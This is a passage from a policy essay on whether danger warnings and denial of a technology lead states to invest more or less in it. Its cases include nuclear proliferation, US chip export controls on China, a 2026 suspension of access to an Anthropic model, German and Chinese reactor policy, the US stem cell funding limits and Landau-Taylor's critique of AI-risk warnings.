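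Denial didn't create Pakistan's wish for a bomb either. Its leaders decided on a weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after losing a war with India and more than two years before India's nuclear test. American pressure probably influenced which route to a bomb Pakistan funded more than whether it funded one.

Pakistan's substitute was also only partly home-grown. Khan had worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in spinning machines called gas centrifuges, and in 1974 he gained access to its classified centrifuge designs. Pakistan lacked the expertise and technology to do the rest alone, so it sent agents to its embassies abroad to obtain them. Tighter controls might have made the project slower and more expensive, or stopped it.

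### Can a state build centrifuges alone?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could now manage without such help, because a basic centrifuge of 1960s design needs neither foreign assistance nor controlled imports. He examined centrifuge development in 20 countries and formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he and his colleagues also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

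*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the same technology, reports that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the states that worried suppliers most, could not make centrifuges on their own and relied on illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp could reply that they bought parts because it was quicker than learning to make them. But if they couldn't have built centrifuges alone, export controls constrained these four states more than his general conclusion implies.

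Kemp accepts that controls limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb, and that they hinder states that cannot organise research well, such as Libya and possibly Iraq.

Kemp's study also gives a reason to doubt that denial leads directly to weapons. Countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuge technology independently but never built a bomb. Kemp thinks most such states were satisfied with having the option of building one, valued their economic and security ties with countries like the United States, and faced no threat serious enough to make them give up those ties. He therefore wants governments to do more to change states' reasons for wanting the weapon.

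### The programmes that never started

Sanctions try to change those reasons by punishing a state for seeking the bomb. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested their effect with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible, sanctions had failed to stop programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting.

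A deterrent can succeed without anyone noticing. Suppose 20 governments would like nuclear weapons, and 15 of them depend on American trade or protection. Those 15 don't start programmes because they fear sanctions. The other five have little to lose, so they start programmes and continue them despite sanctions. Someone who counted only the cases where sanctions were imposed would find five failures and no successes, although the policy prevented 15 of the 20 programmes.

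Nicholas Miller of Brown University wanted to explain why nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple had begun one since. The NPT took effect in 1970, the supplier rules followed India's 1974 test, and the American sanctions policy dates from 1976, so timing alone can't show which of them caused the decline.

Miller has stronger evidence than timing, which is that countries more dependent on the United States were more likely to abstain from seeking nuclear weapons. Supplier rules alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, because they also applied to countries that depended on nobody. American protection might, because an ally that trusts it has less need for its own bomb. South Korea and Taiwan started their programmes before the threat of sanctions was credible, so they could not have taken it into account beforehand. That they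 later gave up those programmes therefore need not contradict Miller's finding that sanctions don't stop existing ones.

Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, is more sceptical of coercion. Her data cover 1945 to 2012, with more than 8,000 observations, each of one country in one year. She found that the most common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage a state to pursue the bomb than to give it up. The most important factor was what the state learned from the tactic about its own security. She recommends reducing a state's demand for the bomb rather than its ability to build one.

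Both findings can be true. If the threat of sanctions deters the more dependent states, governments end up coercing mostly the states with the least to lose, and coercion will look ineffective or counterproductive among them. Petrovics's result could therefore be too pessimistic about coercion in general.

*The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the American think tank CNAS, argues that a threat of sanctions deters a state only if the state believes the threat, would lose more from the sanctions than it would gain from the bomb, and can avoid the sanctions by holding back. Governments have trouble assuring states of the last condition. In another ISSF discussion, a reviewer of Miller's later book cited President Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how tempting it is for presidents to abandon the other party's commitments.

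South Korea could protect its relationship with the United States by giving up its nuclear weapons programme. Denial often offers no such reward for restraint. If suppliers will refuse a state the technology whatever it does, their refusal only gives it a reason to build its own.

### Chips for China

China is close to that position with AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. On 7 October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling China the most advanced chips and much of the equipment for making them, and said it would normally refuse the licences. It was concerned about China's weapons, military planning and surveillance, but it didn't offer to supply the chips again if China limited its use of AI.

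Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with slower versions that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 the US government extended the controls to cover them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but in July it said it would allow them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

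Chinese state investment in chips began well before these controls were introduced in 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the industry, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for Chinese producers to supply 70% of the country's core components and materials by 2025. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019.

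A third fund, set up after the controls, was larger than either of the first two. But the second fund was already nearly 50% larger than the first, so the third would probably have been larger even without the controls. To measure their effect, one would need to know how much the third fund exceeded that earlier growth trend and what Chinese officials had planned before October 2022.

Earlier American actions make the trend hard to interpret. In April 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which soon had to stop most of its business. The ban ended in July, but in May 2019 the United States restricted sales to Huawei, a much larger company. Both actions came before the second fund. If they helped persuade Beijing to enlarge it, denial had already raised Chinese spending by 2019, and a comparison that starts in 2022 would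 miss that increase.

States that faced no chip export controls also spent more on their chip industries. In August 2022 the United States set aside about $52 billion for its own, and the European Union adopted a chip law in 2023. A worldwide shortage during the pandemic had shown how much depended on a few factories, many of them in Taiwan. China would therefore probably have increased its spending even without American controls, much as Sudland did without a warning from its own scientists. The comparison with the United States is imperfect because it subsidized chips partly to compete with China.

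Announced sums are also an unreliable measure of effort. An investment fund's capital is money that its backers promise to provide over several years, and it doesn't include tax breaks or help from provincial governments. In the summer of 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the Big Fund's money, so some of the spending may have produced little.

The controls had a clearer effect on China's AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia, which the state funds had struggled to do. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to avoid it. The regulators may have calculated that buying American chips again would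 weaken a domestic chip industry that China had already paid for and would need if Washington blocked sales again.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can deny access to an AI model much faster than access to chips. Customers keep the chips they have already bought, but many use AI models over the internet, and the company running the model can cut them off at once.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Fable 5 model for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos in April, and Fable 5 is a version of it with guardrails (Sevenard and Cook, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). The order was temporary, but the European Commission urgently studied its effects, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a working lunch with G7 leaders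 about it.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay on AI policy, attributes the order to worries about cybersecurity at home, so it does not seem to have been an attempt to hold back America's allies. In his account, the government used export controls because they were the most powerful tool available at short notice, and other countries were "mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy".

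If Leicht is right, the suspension shows another way danger framing can lead to investment. A government that considers a technology dangerous restricts it, and other countries then fear losing access and consider building their own. They only have to believe that they need the technology, not that it is dangerous. The countries most affected may be allies that had relied on the supplier because they trusted it.

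George Williamson, the head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, argued for British AI in October by saying that the country shouldn't depend solely on systems that others could restrict or switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the probabilities that some people in the industry give for AI wiping out humanity. He was evidently persuaded by the possibility of losing access rather than by warnings of human extinction.

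### Money, pledges and speeches about sovereign AI

Sovereign AI means models, chips and data centres that a state controls without depending on a foreign supplier. On 7 July, 25 days after the American order, the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In passages that Sevenard and Cook quote, it called for Europe to develop "sovereign general-purpose frontier AI capabilities" and warned against relying on foreign systems that "others can suddenly switch off".

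That second phrase fits the suspension closely, but the wider argument predates it. On 11 June, the day before the order, a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a scenario in which Europe comes to depend on American AI while the United States does not depend on Europe in the same way. The Commission may also have drafted much of its plan before the order. Earlier drafts would show whether the suspension led to the call for European AI or only made its wording more urgent.

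European governments had also committed money to AI before June 2026, as these examples show.

| | Kind of commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, £225 million | Money spent | In full operation from 2025 |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, up to £500 million | Money pledged | 2025 |
| The EU's InvestAI, €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres | Money pledged, much of it private | February 2025 |
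| The Commission's call for European frontier AI | Statement of policy | July 2026 |
| Williamson's case for British AI | Interview | October 2026 |

The suspension can't have caused the three sums in the table. The two later statements could be responses to it, but neither is a budget. Governments usually need more than a few months to change their budgets, so the suspension could still affect spending.

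Even the money already spent buys only limited independence. Isambard-AI is in Bristol but runs on Nvidia's chips, which Washington could also withhold. A country that wanted to control every part of its AI would need to make the chips too, or at least buy them from a supplier it trusted more.

Leicht accepts that a country has reason to build its own highly capable AI, however high the cost, if the most capable AI gives its owners a decisive advantage and the United States remains unreliable. He thinks no single middle power could afford it, and suggests a coalition starting with the EU, Canada and Australia. The coalition would need public money because the capital markets of middle powers are too shallow. He calls current EU efforts "massively underfunded" and admits that readers may take his plan as proof that the project is impossible.

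The American government could break up such a coalition by offering members data centres and exemptions from its export controls. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. In Miller's study, dependence on the United States discouraged states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, and it may also discourage them from building frontier AI. With AI, however, the United States would have to offer reliable access in return, and the suspension made such an offer harder to believe. Leicht still thinks it best for countries to negotiate secure access and make themselves useful to the American industry.

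Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe could carry out such a project soon, because its energy is expensive, its permits are slow, it is short of advanced chips and it can't match American salaries. They are openly hostile to European regulation and may overstate how much it contributes to these obstacles, but the obstacles are real. If they are too great, Europe is like Norvia with the 90-million-crown factory, and denial will lead to complaints and dependence rather than a European rival to Anthropic.

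Williamson's proposal is much cheaper. He said the Turing Institute couldn't match the budgets of the large AI companies but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups. These would give Britain some AI that nobody else could switch off, but wouldn't replace the most capable American models.

The United States has cut Britain off from a technology before. The 1946 law that put American atomic energy under civilian control also stopped the country from sharing atomic secrets, even with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. They had reasons besides the cut-off, including fear of the Soviet Union, and the government had approved a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, before the law passed. But the cut-off meant Britain had to do the work alone. The United States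 resumed close cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

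## Where warnings and prohibitions lowered investment

Britain became the third country with nuclear weapons in 1952 and France the fourth in 1960. Many officials expected others to follow. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

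Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so he had a reason to choose alarming numbers. He also forecast only what might happen "unless we are successful", and governments signed a partial test ban that August. The forecast may have failed because warnings like his persuaded governments not to build the bomb, but it would also have failed if few had ever wanted it.

*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver, namely today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. Another published summary of the paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, which shows how hard it is to say when a programme begins. MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not* includes South Korea among the wealthy countries that chose not to pursue weapons, although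 South Korea had started a programme in the 1970s. On any of these counts, as on Maas's, most of the states that considered nuclear weapons never acquired them.

### Why most states stopped

Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state builds the bomb only if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably protects it against. It must also be strong enough, or protected enough, that its enemies don't attack the programme before it succeeds. West Germany and Japan faced serious threats but had American protection. Iraq had enemies and no such ally, and Israeli aircraft destroyed its reactor in 1981.

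The protector can also apply pressure, as the United States did to South Korea and Taiwan. Gheorghe calls great powers that block the nuclear trade "thwarters" and thinks the conditions that let them do so may be eroding.

Both explanations hold even if the abstaining state doesn't fear the bomb, but they depend on the great powers fearing its spread, since otherwise they would have had less reason to block sales or threaten friendly states. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* makes this point about power reactors. A country with a nuclear energy programme is more likely to get caught if it also works on a bomb, and it has more to lose from sanctions. Both obstacles exist largely because policymakers worried from the start that reactors would lead to bombs. The article suggests that their fear was partly a "self-defeating prophecy". If so, the alarm led governments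 to invest in inspection and diplomacy, and other states built fewer weapons as a result.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to assess because states chose whether to join, and many early signatories had already decided against the bomb. France and China stayed out at first, and so did Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, several of which had active programmes. An essay on the history website Bunk describes the early treaty as "more signal than barrier" and notes that states kept improving their nuclear capabilities but stopped short of building a weapon. The treaty could still help a state that wanted to abstain but didn't trust its neighbours, because inspections offered some evidence that they were abstaining too. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had long suspected each other, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Both joined the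 treaty later in the decade.

In a 1996 article on why states build nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the weapons are also symbols of a state's identity, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what they symbolized. When France tested its bomb in 1960, it joined the great powers. In the early 1990s, keeping the Soviet weapons on its territory would have put Ukraine in the company of states like Iraq and North Korea. Ukraine gave them up, but it also received American money, Russian reactor fuel and written security assurances, and it had never had full control of the weapons, so its decision doesn't prove that norms were decisive.

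Sagan considered this explanation alongside two others, national security and the interests of groups within the state. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021) tested the three on Pakistan, France, Egypt and South Africa and found each important but insufficient on its own.

Tannenwald's nuclear taboo applies to using nuclear weapons, but it could also lower investment indirectly. A government gets less value from a weapon it can hardly ever use. The taboo may also make states without the bomb feel safer. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, apparently without expecting a nuclear response. In Norvia's game, the taboo reduces V, the advantage of building alone, and L, the loss from being left behind. But it reduces the bomb's value as a last resort against invasion much less. Pakistan and North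 Korea built the bomb long after the taboo had formed.

### Sweden

Sweden is a useful test because it had no formal ally, could probably have built a bomb, and had a long public argument about whether to do so. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, recounts that early in the Cold War the country's leaders planned to acquire nuclear weapons, but by the 1960s Sweden was an international leader of the disarmament movement. The Stimson Center's *Atomic Bombast* lists Sweden as a "virtual" nuclear state, one with the knowledge, technology and access to materials for an arsenal that it chose not to build.

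In 1954 the commander of the Swedish armed forces publicly called for nuclear weapons. The women's federation of the governing Social Democrats publicly opposed them in 1956, and a campaign by writers and other public figures followed. Because the party was divided, the government put off the decision. It paid for research on protection against nuclear attack but did not approve a weapons programme. The research also taught Swedish scientists much about bombs. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

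The campaign came before the government's delay and helped to split the party that had to decide, so the warnings were probably one cause of the delay, but not the only one. A bomb would have taken money from the air force and other services, and many Swedish officers came to think it wasn't worth that. The United States opposed a Swedish bomb, and Swedish planners privately expected American help in a war. The warnings may have mattered mainly by delaying the decision until these other arguments had become stronger.

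### Does alarm make the bomb more attractive?

In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons have been of little use to their owners, and that alarm about their spread has given them a prestige they don't deserve. A leader who hears that a few warheads would terrify the great powers may conclude that having them would win him respect. Ishii supposedly drew a similar inference from the Geneva Protocol, though he concluded that the banned weapons worked rather than that they would bring status.

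South Africa fits Mueller's argument poorly. Wellerstein records in *Proliferation, Nuclear* that it developed a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. According to MIT News, it is the only country outside the major powers to have acquired nuclear weapons while hiding them from almost everyone else. The weapons could bring no prestige while they were secret, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed them only in March 1993, after the country had destroyed them. Giving them up improved its reputation abroad. International alarm had therefore made renouncing the bomb more prestigious than owning it.

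Prestige probably wasn't the main reason for South Africa's decision, though. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and the white government was about to negotiate an end to its own rule. Some observers suspect the government didn't want its successor to inherit the weapons.

North Korea gives Mueller more support. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and in 2018 its leader, Kim Jong Un, met President Trump in Singapore. A small, poor country would hardly have received so much attention if its weapons had not frightened anyone.

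North Korea started operating the reactor that produced its first plutonium in 1986, well before most of the alarm about its nuclear program. It also had security reasons to want a bomb. American nuclear weapons were stationed in South Korea until 1991, and North Korea's protector, the Soviet Union, then collapsed. North Korea continued testing in 2016 and 2017, even though the tests brought only heavier sanctions. The alarm clearly let North Korea demand more in return for restraint, but it is less clear that the country would have stopped if everyone had ignored its program.

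New nuclear weapons programmes became much rarer after 1980, as Miller noted. If alarm about proliferation generally made the bomb more attractive, more states should have started programmes as the alarm grew. Mueller could reply that the weapon is so useless that few states would want it even if alarm inflated its prestige. That would explain the small number of programmes, but it would also mean that the harm he attributes to alarm was limited to a few states.

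### Reactors after Chernobyl and Fukushima

When a civil technology goes wrong, it is most likely to harm the citizens of the country that built it, as fallout from nuclear tests did. A government therefore has less reason to respond to a warning by trying to keep up with a rival.

Fear of nuclear weapons nevertheless encouraged state investment in nuclear power at first. In *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a Scientific American review of a book by the historian Spencer Weart, David Ropeik describes President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme as largely a propaganda campaign to calm that fear. Eisenhower's administration promoted nuclear power and commissioned a Disney film about it. In 1956, three-quarters of Americans surveyed supported it.

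The fear later extended to reactors. Ropeik writes that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania effectively ended the development of nuclear power in the United States. He says opponents had already caused legal obstacles and delays that made nuclear power too expensive to compete. Weak demand for electricity and high interest rates also hurt the industry. Utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the accident, so it accelerated a decline that had already begun.

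Germany and China responded very differently to the same two nuclear accidents. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread fallout over southern Germany in April 1986. West Germany finished the reactors it was building but started no more. In 2002 a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to close all reactors gradually. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

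On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down. By the summer, parliament had voted to close eight of the country's 17 reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce.

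This case does well on the tests of timing, documents and trend. The reversal came within days of the accident, Merkel told parliament that Fukushima had changed her view of nuclear risk, and the plan from a few months earlier shows what the government would otherwise have done. The German wish to close reactors was already decades old, but the accident brought the closures forward by many years.

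China had no operating power reactors at the time of the Chernobyl accident. About a million people in Hong Kong signed a petition against a plant planned nearby at Daya Bay, but construction began the next year. After Fukushima, the Chinese government stopped approving new plants and inspected the existing ones. It resumed approvals in October 2012, with stricter safety standards and a lower target for 2020, and allowed new plants only on the coast. Fear therefore delayed the programme by about a year and a half and reduced its planned growth, but China still went from 13 reactors in March 2011 to more than 50 now.

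The political systems explain part of the difference. German opponents had a party, elections and courts, while the Hong Kong petitioners had no vote on Daya Bay. But local fear could stop a project in China too. In July 2013 the authorities in Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, cancelled a uranium processing plant within days of a street protest.

Germany and China also had different alternatives to nuclear power. Electricity use in Germany was barely growing, and the country had coal, gas and well-established subsidies for wind and solar power. In China, demand was rising fast and the main alternative was coal, whose smoke the public already resented. The two countries differ in so many other ways that one comparison can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

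Germany also lost no military advantage by closing its reactors. It had renounced nuclear weapons, and French reactors did not threaten it. Merkel's critics complained about electricity prices and coal smoke, but they did not claim that the country had left itself defenceless.

### The American limits on stem cell research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The main objection to the research was that obtaining the cells destroys an embryo, so the case concerns a moral warning more than a physical danger. However, economists have measured the policy's effects unusually well.

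Bush allowed federal money for work on cell lines that already existed and refused it for any created later. He did not restrict private, state or local money. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin had first isolated the cells in 1998, and the government had not yet awarded any grants for research on them. Federal spending in this field therefore began under the restriction, reaching about $24 million in 2005 and $88 million in 2008. The Clinton administration had already invited applications under looser rules, so the fair comparison is with what the government would have spent under those rules. The spending figures alone therefore don't show that the limits raised investment.

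Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect on research rather than spending. They collected 16 important early papers on stem cells and counted how often American and foreign scientists cited them each year. They did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was also an American breakthrough of 1998 but faced no restriction. If American citations of the stem cell papers fell relative to foreign ones, and those of the RNA interference papers did not, the policy was the likely reason.

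American follow-up research was 35–40% below the expected level on average. The gap was about 59% in 2002 and 2003, narrowed to 29% from 2004 to 2007, and was no longer statistically significant by 2007. The decline started in 2001, too early for Bush's August announcement to have affected many papers. Furman and colleagues attribute this early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put the pending applications on hold.

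The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions did not. The limit on federal money had the least effect on scientists who could most easily find other funding. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect on American research. They counted publications up to 2010 and compared countries by how strictly each regulated this research.

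| Share of world publications | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Vakili and colleagues also saw a lag in the early 2000s, but only 42 of the 1,847 papers they found came from the field's first five years, so a share for the whole period is a very poor measure of those years. They also cite research showing that the American share did fall in work on creating new cell lines, which the policy targeted.

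Countries with strict rules, such as Germany and Italy, did much less of this research than their strength in related fields would predict. Many of them prohibited at least some of the work, whereas the United States only withheld federal money. This suggests that prohibition reduced research more than a limit on one source of funds did. But those countries may also have had fewer scientists and sponsors who wanted to pursue the work, for the same moral reasons that produced the laws.

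### California's reply

In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 71*, 2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the measure won 59% of the vote and was designed to repudiate Bush's policy. The state could borrow up to $350 million a year, more than 14 times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005.

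Bush's stem cell policy is the clearest case of a restriction on a civil technology leading a public authority to spend more. In the Los Angeles Times' *Benefits of Stem Cell Bond Issue in Question*, a columnist suggested that Bush might have unwittingly done stem cell researchers a big favour. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that his policy had increased funding worldwide by mobilising states, companies and donors.

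California's money came too late to explain the early recovery in research. Even New Jersey, the first state to hand out research grants, did so only in December 2005, more than a year after the recovery began. Furman and colleagues report that only a limited part of the approved state money had become research grants by 2007. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million that year, and found that publications grew fastest afterwards in the states that had started funding early.

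Most California voters did not share Bush's objection. They funded the research because they hoped for cures and thought he was wrong to limit it, not because his warning had convinced them that the cells were powerful. The restriction also did not cover state money, so its opponents could easily fund the research that way. In 2009 President Obama lifted the federal limits that had prompted the spending, but Californians approved another $5.5 billion in 2020, with 51% in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)*.

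The evidence of a reaction abroad is thinner. Furman and colleagues write that Britain, Israel and several Asian countries generally increased their commitment in hopes of gaining an advantage, but that few countries radically changed their rules because of the American policy. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, some people working in the field in China, India and Brazil said American reluctance had given them a real chance to make a difference. Soviet leaders may have seen a similar opportunity in a rival's restraint on germ weapons. The interviews do not show how much more governments in China, India and Brazil spent.

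A related restriction drew no comparable response. In 2019 the first Trump administration limited federal funding for research that used fetal tissue from abortions, and the Biden administration lifted the limits in 2021. HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports that federal spending on such research fell from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in 2024, so it was still low three years after the limits were lifted. Scientists may have been reluctant to start projects that the next president could stop, and substitutes such as miniature organs grown from cells were improving. In January 2026 the second Trump administration ended the funding. The Independent's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reports that the director of the National Institutes of Health said the agency would also ask for comments on reducing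 its reliance on embryonic stem cells.

### When fear lowers spending

Fear of a technology is more likely to lower state spending on it if the harm would fall on the country that builds it. Germans worried about German reactors, and Germany could remove that danger by closing them, whatever other countries did. A Swedish bomb would also have endangered Sweden, because it would have given the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. As in Norvia's game, this kind of danger can deter a state even when its rival is building the technology.

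Warnings and prohibitions are also more likely to lower investment when the technology offers little military advantage. A government that gives up reactors or stem cell research may lose money and scientists, but it doesn't risk losing a war. South Africa's bomb lost most of its military purpose when Cuban troops left Angola. Whether this condition holds depends partly on what officials believe, and warnings can convince them either that a weapon is unusable or that it is decisive.

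A technology is easier to give up when a substitute is available. Germany had other sources of electricity, and Sweden could spend the money on aircraft instead. Other sources of funding, however, can keep research going, as when donors and California taxpayers gave stem cell scientists a way around the federal limits.

An ally's security guarantee mainly reduces what a state loses by being left behind. It seems to be the most important of the four for nuclear weapons, because many states that could have built them were under American protection. The United States also paid for part of their restraint by keeping a nuclear arsenal large enough to protect them.

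These conditions come from the cases they are meant to explain, so those cases can't test them, but two earlier decisions provide a partial test. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons met two of the conditions, because the weapons offered little military advantage and a substitute was available. In the hydrogen bomb debate, the harm would have fallen mostly on the enemy, the United States had no stronger ally to protect it, and Truman's advisers did not accept ordinary atomic bombs as a substitute.

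The conditions can also lapse. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s to keep American protection, but in recent polls a large majority of South Koreans have favoured having nuclear weapons. Many of them doubt that the United States would risk an attack on American cities to defend South Korea, now that North Korea has missiles that might reach the United States.

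## Warnings about AI and state AI programmes

AI meets few of the conditions under which fear has lowered state spending. Governments expect it to bring a military advantage, they have no obvious substitute for it, and a country that held back could still suffer if a rival's AI caused a disaster. Warnings about AI would therefore probably reduce state investment less than warnings about nuclear reactors did. Some critics argue that the warnings have actually increased investment.

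### Landau-Taylor's argument

In his January 2025 essay, Landau-Taylor criticises the people he calls "AI Doomers", who fear that AI smarter than humans will destroy humanity and who want governments to slow or stop it. His argument has four steps:

1. A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that such AI is possible and would be enormously powerful.
2. Listeners can believe this and ignore the call for caution.
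3. Technology entrepreneurs did exactly that in the 2010s, and founded the companies that now lead the field.
4. The US government will do the same if the warnings convince it. It will fund AI research for military purposes, as he thinks it has done with every powerful technology it took seriously in the past hundred years.

The first step is hard to dispute, because claiming that a machine might kill everyone implies that it would be powerful, but the other steps need evidence.

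Landau-Taylor also denies that slowing AI down would do any good. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so the government would probably handle AI less competently in 2035 than in 2025. But many people who want a delay would use it for technical research on controlling AI, and that research can accumulate even while governments decline.

### Did warnings create the companies?

The evidence for the third step is mostly about personal connections. According to Landau-Taylor, Peter Thiel was the first investor in DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Thiel also donated to an institute founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear of superintelligent AI, and he met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. In 2015 Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety, and within months they co-founded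 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. In 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded much of the work on AI risk, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Until 2022 leaders of the same movement openly encouraged talented people to work for the AI companies.

In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leaders why they expected an awareness campaign to help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. He reports that both already knew the objection and accepted that the campaign might have that effect.

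Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares unintentionally support part of this account. In "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?", a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall telling Musk and Sam Altman, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also recall advising Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, before he joined OpenAI, against scaling up AI. They tell these stories to show that people with no commercial motive were warning about AI years ago, but the stories also show that several founders heard the warning in person and went ahead.

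These founders might have built AI companies anyway. Sutskever was already a leading researcher when he signed the letter. In 2012 he and two colleagues at the University of Toronto built a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies then competed to hire people with their skills. Google and Facebook valued AI for search, advertising and translation, regardless of any theory about human extinction.

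The later boom also followed a demonstration. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January 2023. The best-known public warnings came afterwards. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause, and a one-sentence statement in May warned of the risk of extinction.

The warnings of the 2010s therefore probably influenced who founded the leading companies and helped them attract some early money and staff. They explain much less of the hundreds of billions invested later. People who heard the same warnings and decided not to build AI are also easy to overlook, because they founded no companies.

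Even if Landau-Taylor is right about the founders, that is weak evidence about states. He concedes that in 2013 he and others expected a race against foreign projects on the scale of the Space Race, but the race that developed was between American companies pursuing profit. A founder needs a few investors who believe him, while a government has to budget the money and usually does so with a rival in mind.

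### Does Washington always build?

The fourth step relies on a very broad claim about American history. The hydrogen bomb fits that claim well, but the alarm over recombinant DNA doesn't. The US government responded to that alarm in 1976 with safety rules for the research it funded, and it kept funding the research mainly as medicine instead of starting a weapons programme.

The United States also gave up germ weapons in 1969. Officials were never convinced that germs were useful in war, so Landau-Taylor could answer that they hadn't taken the technology seriously. But if he said that of every technology the government declined to build, no case could contradict his claim.

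He expects the government to take over the research that companies do now, probably with the same researchers. If the military hired 500 people away from AI companies, state investment would rise, but the total amount of research might not. His prediction could therefore come true without the warnings speeding up AI.

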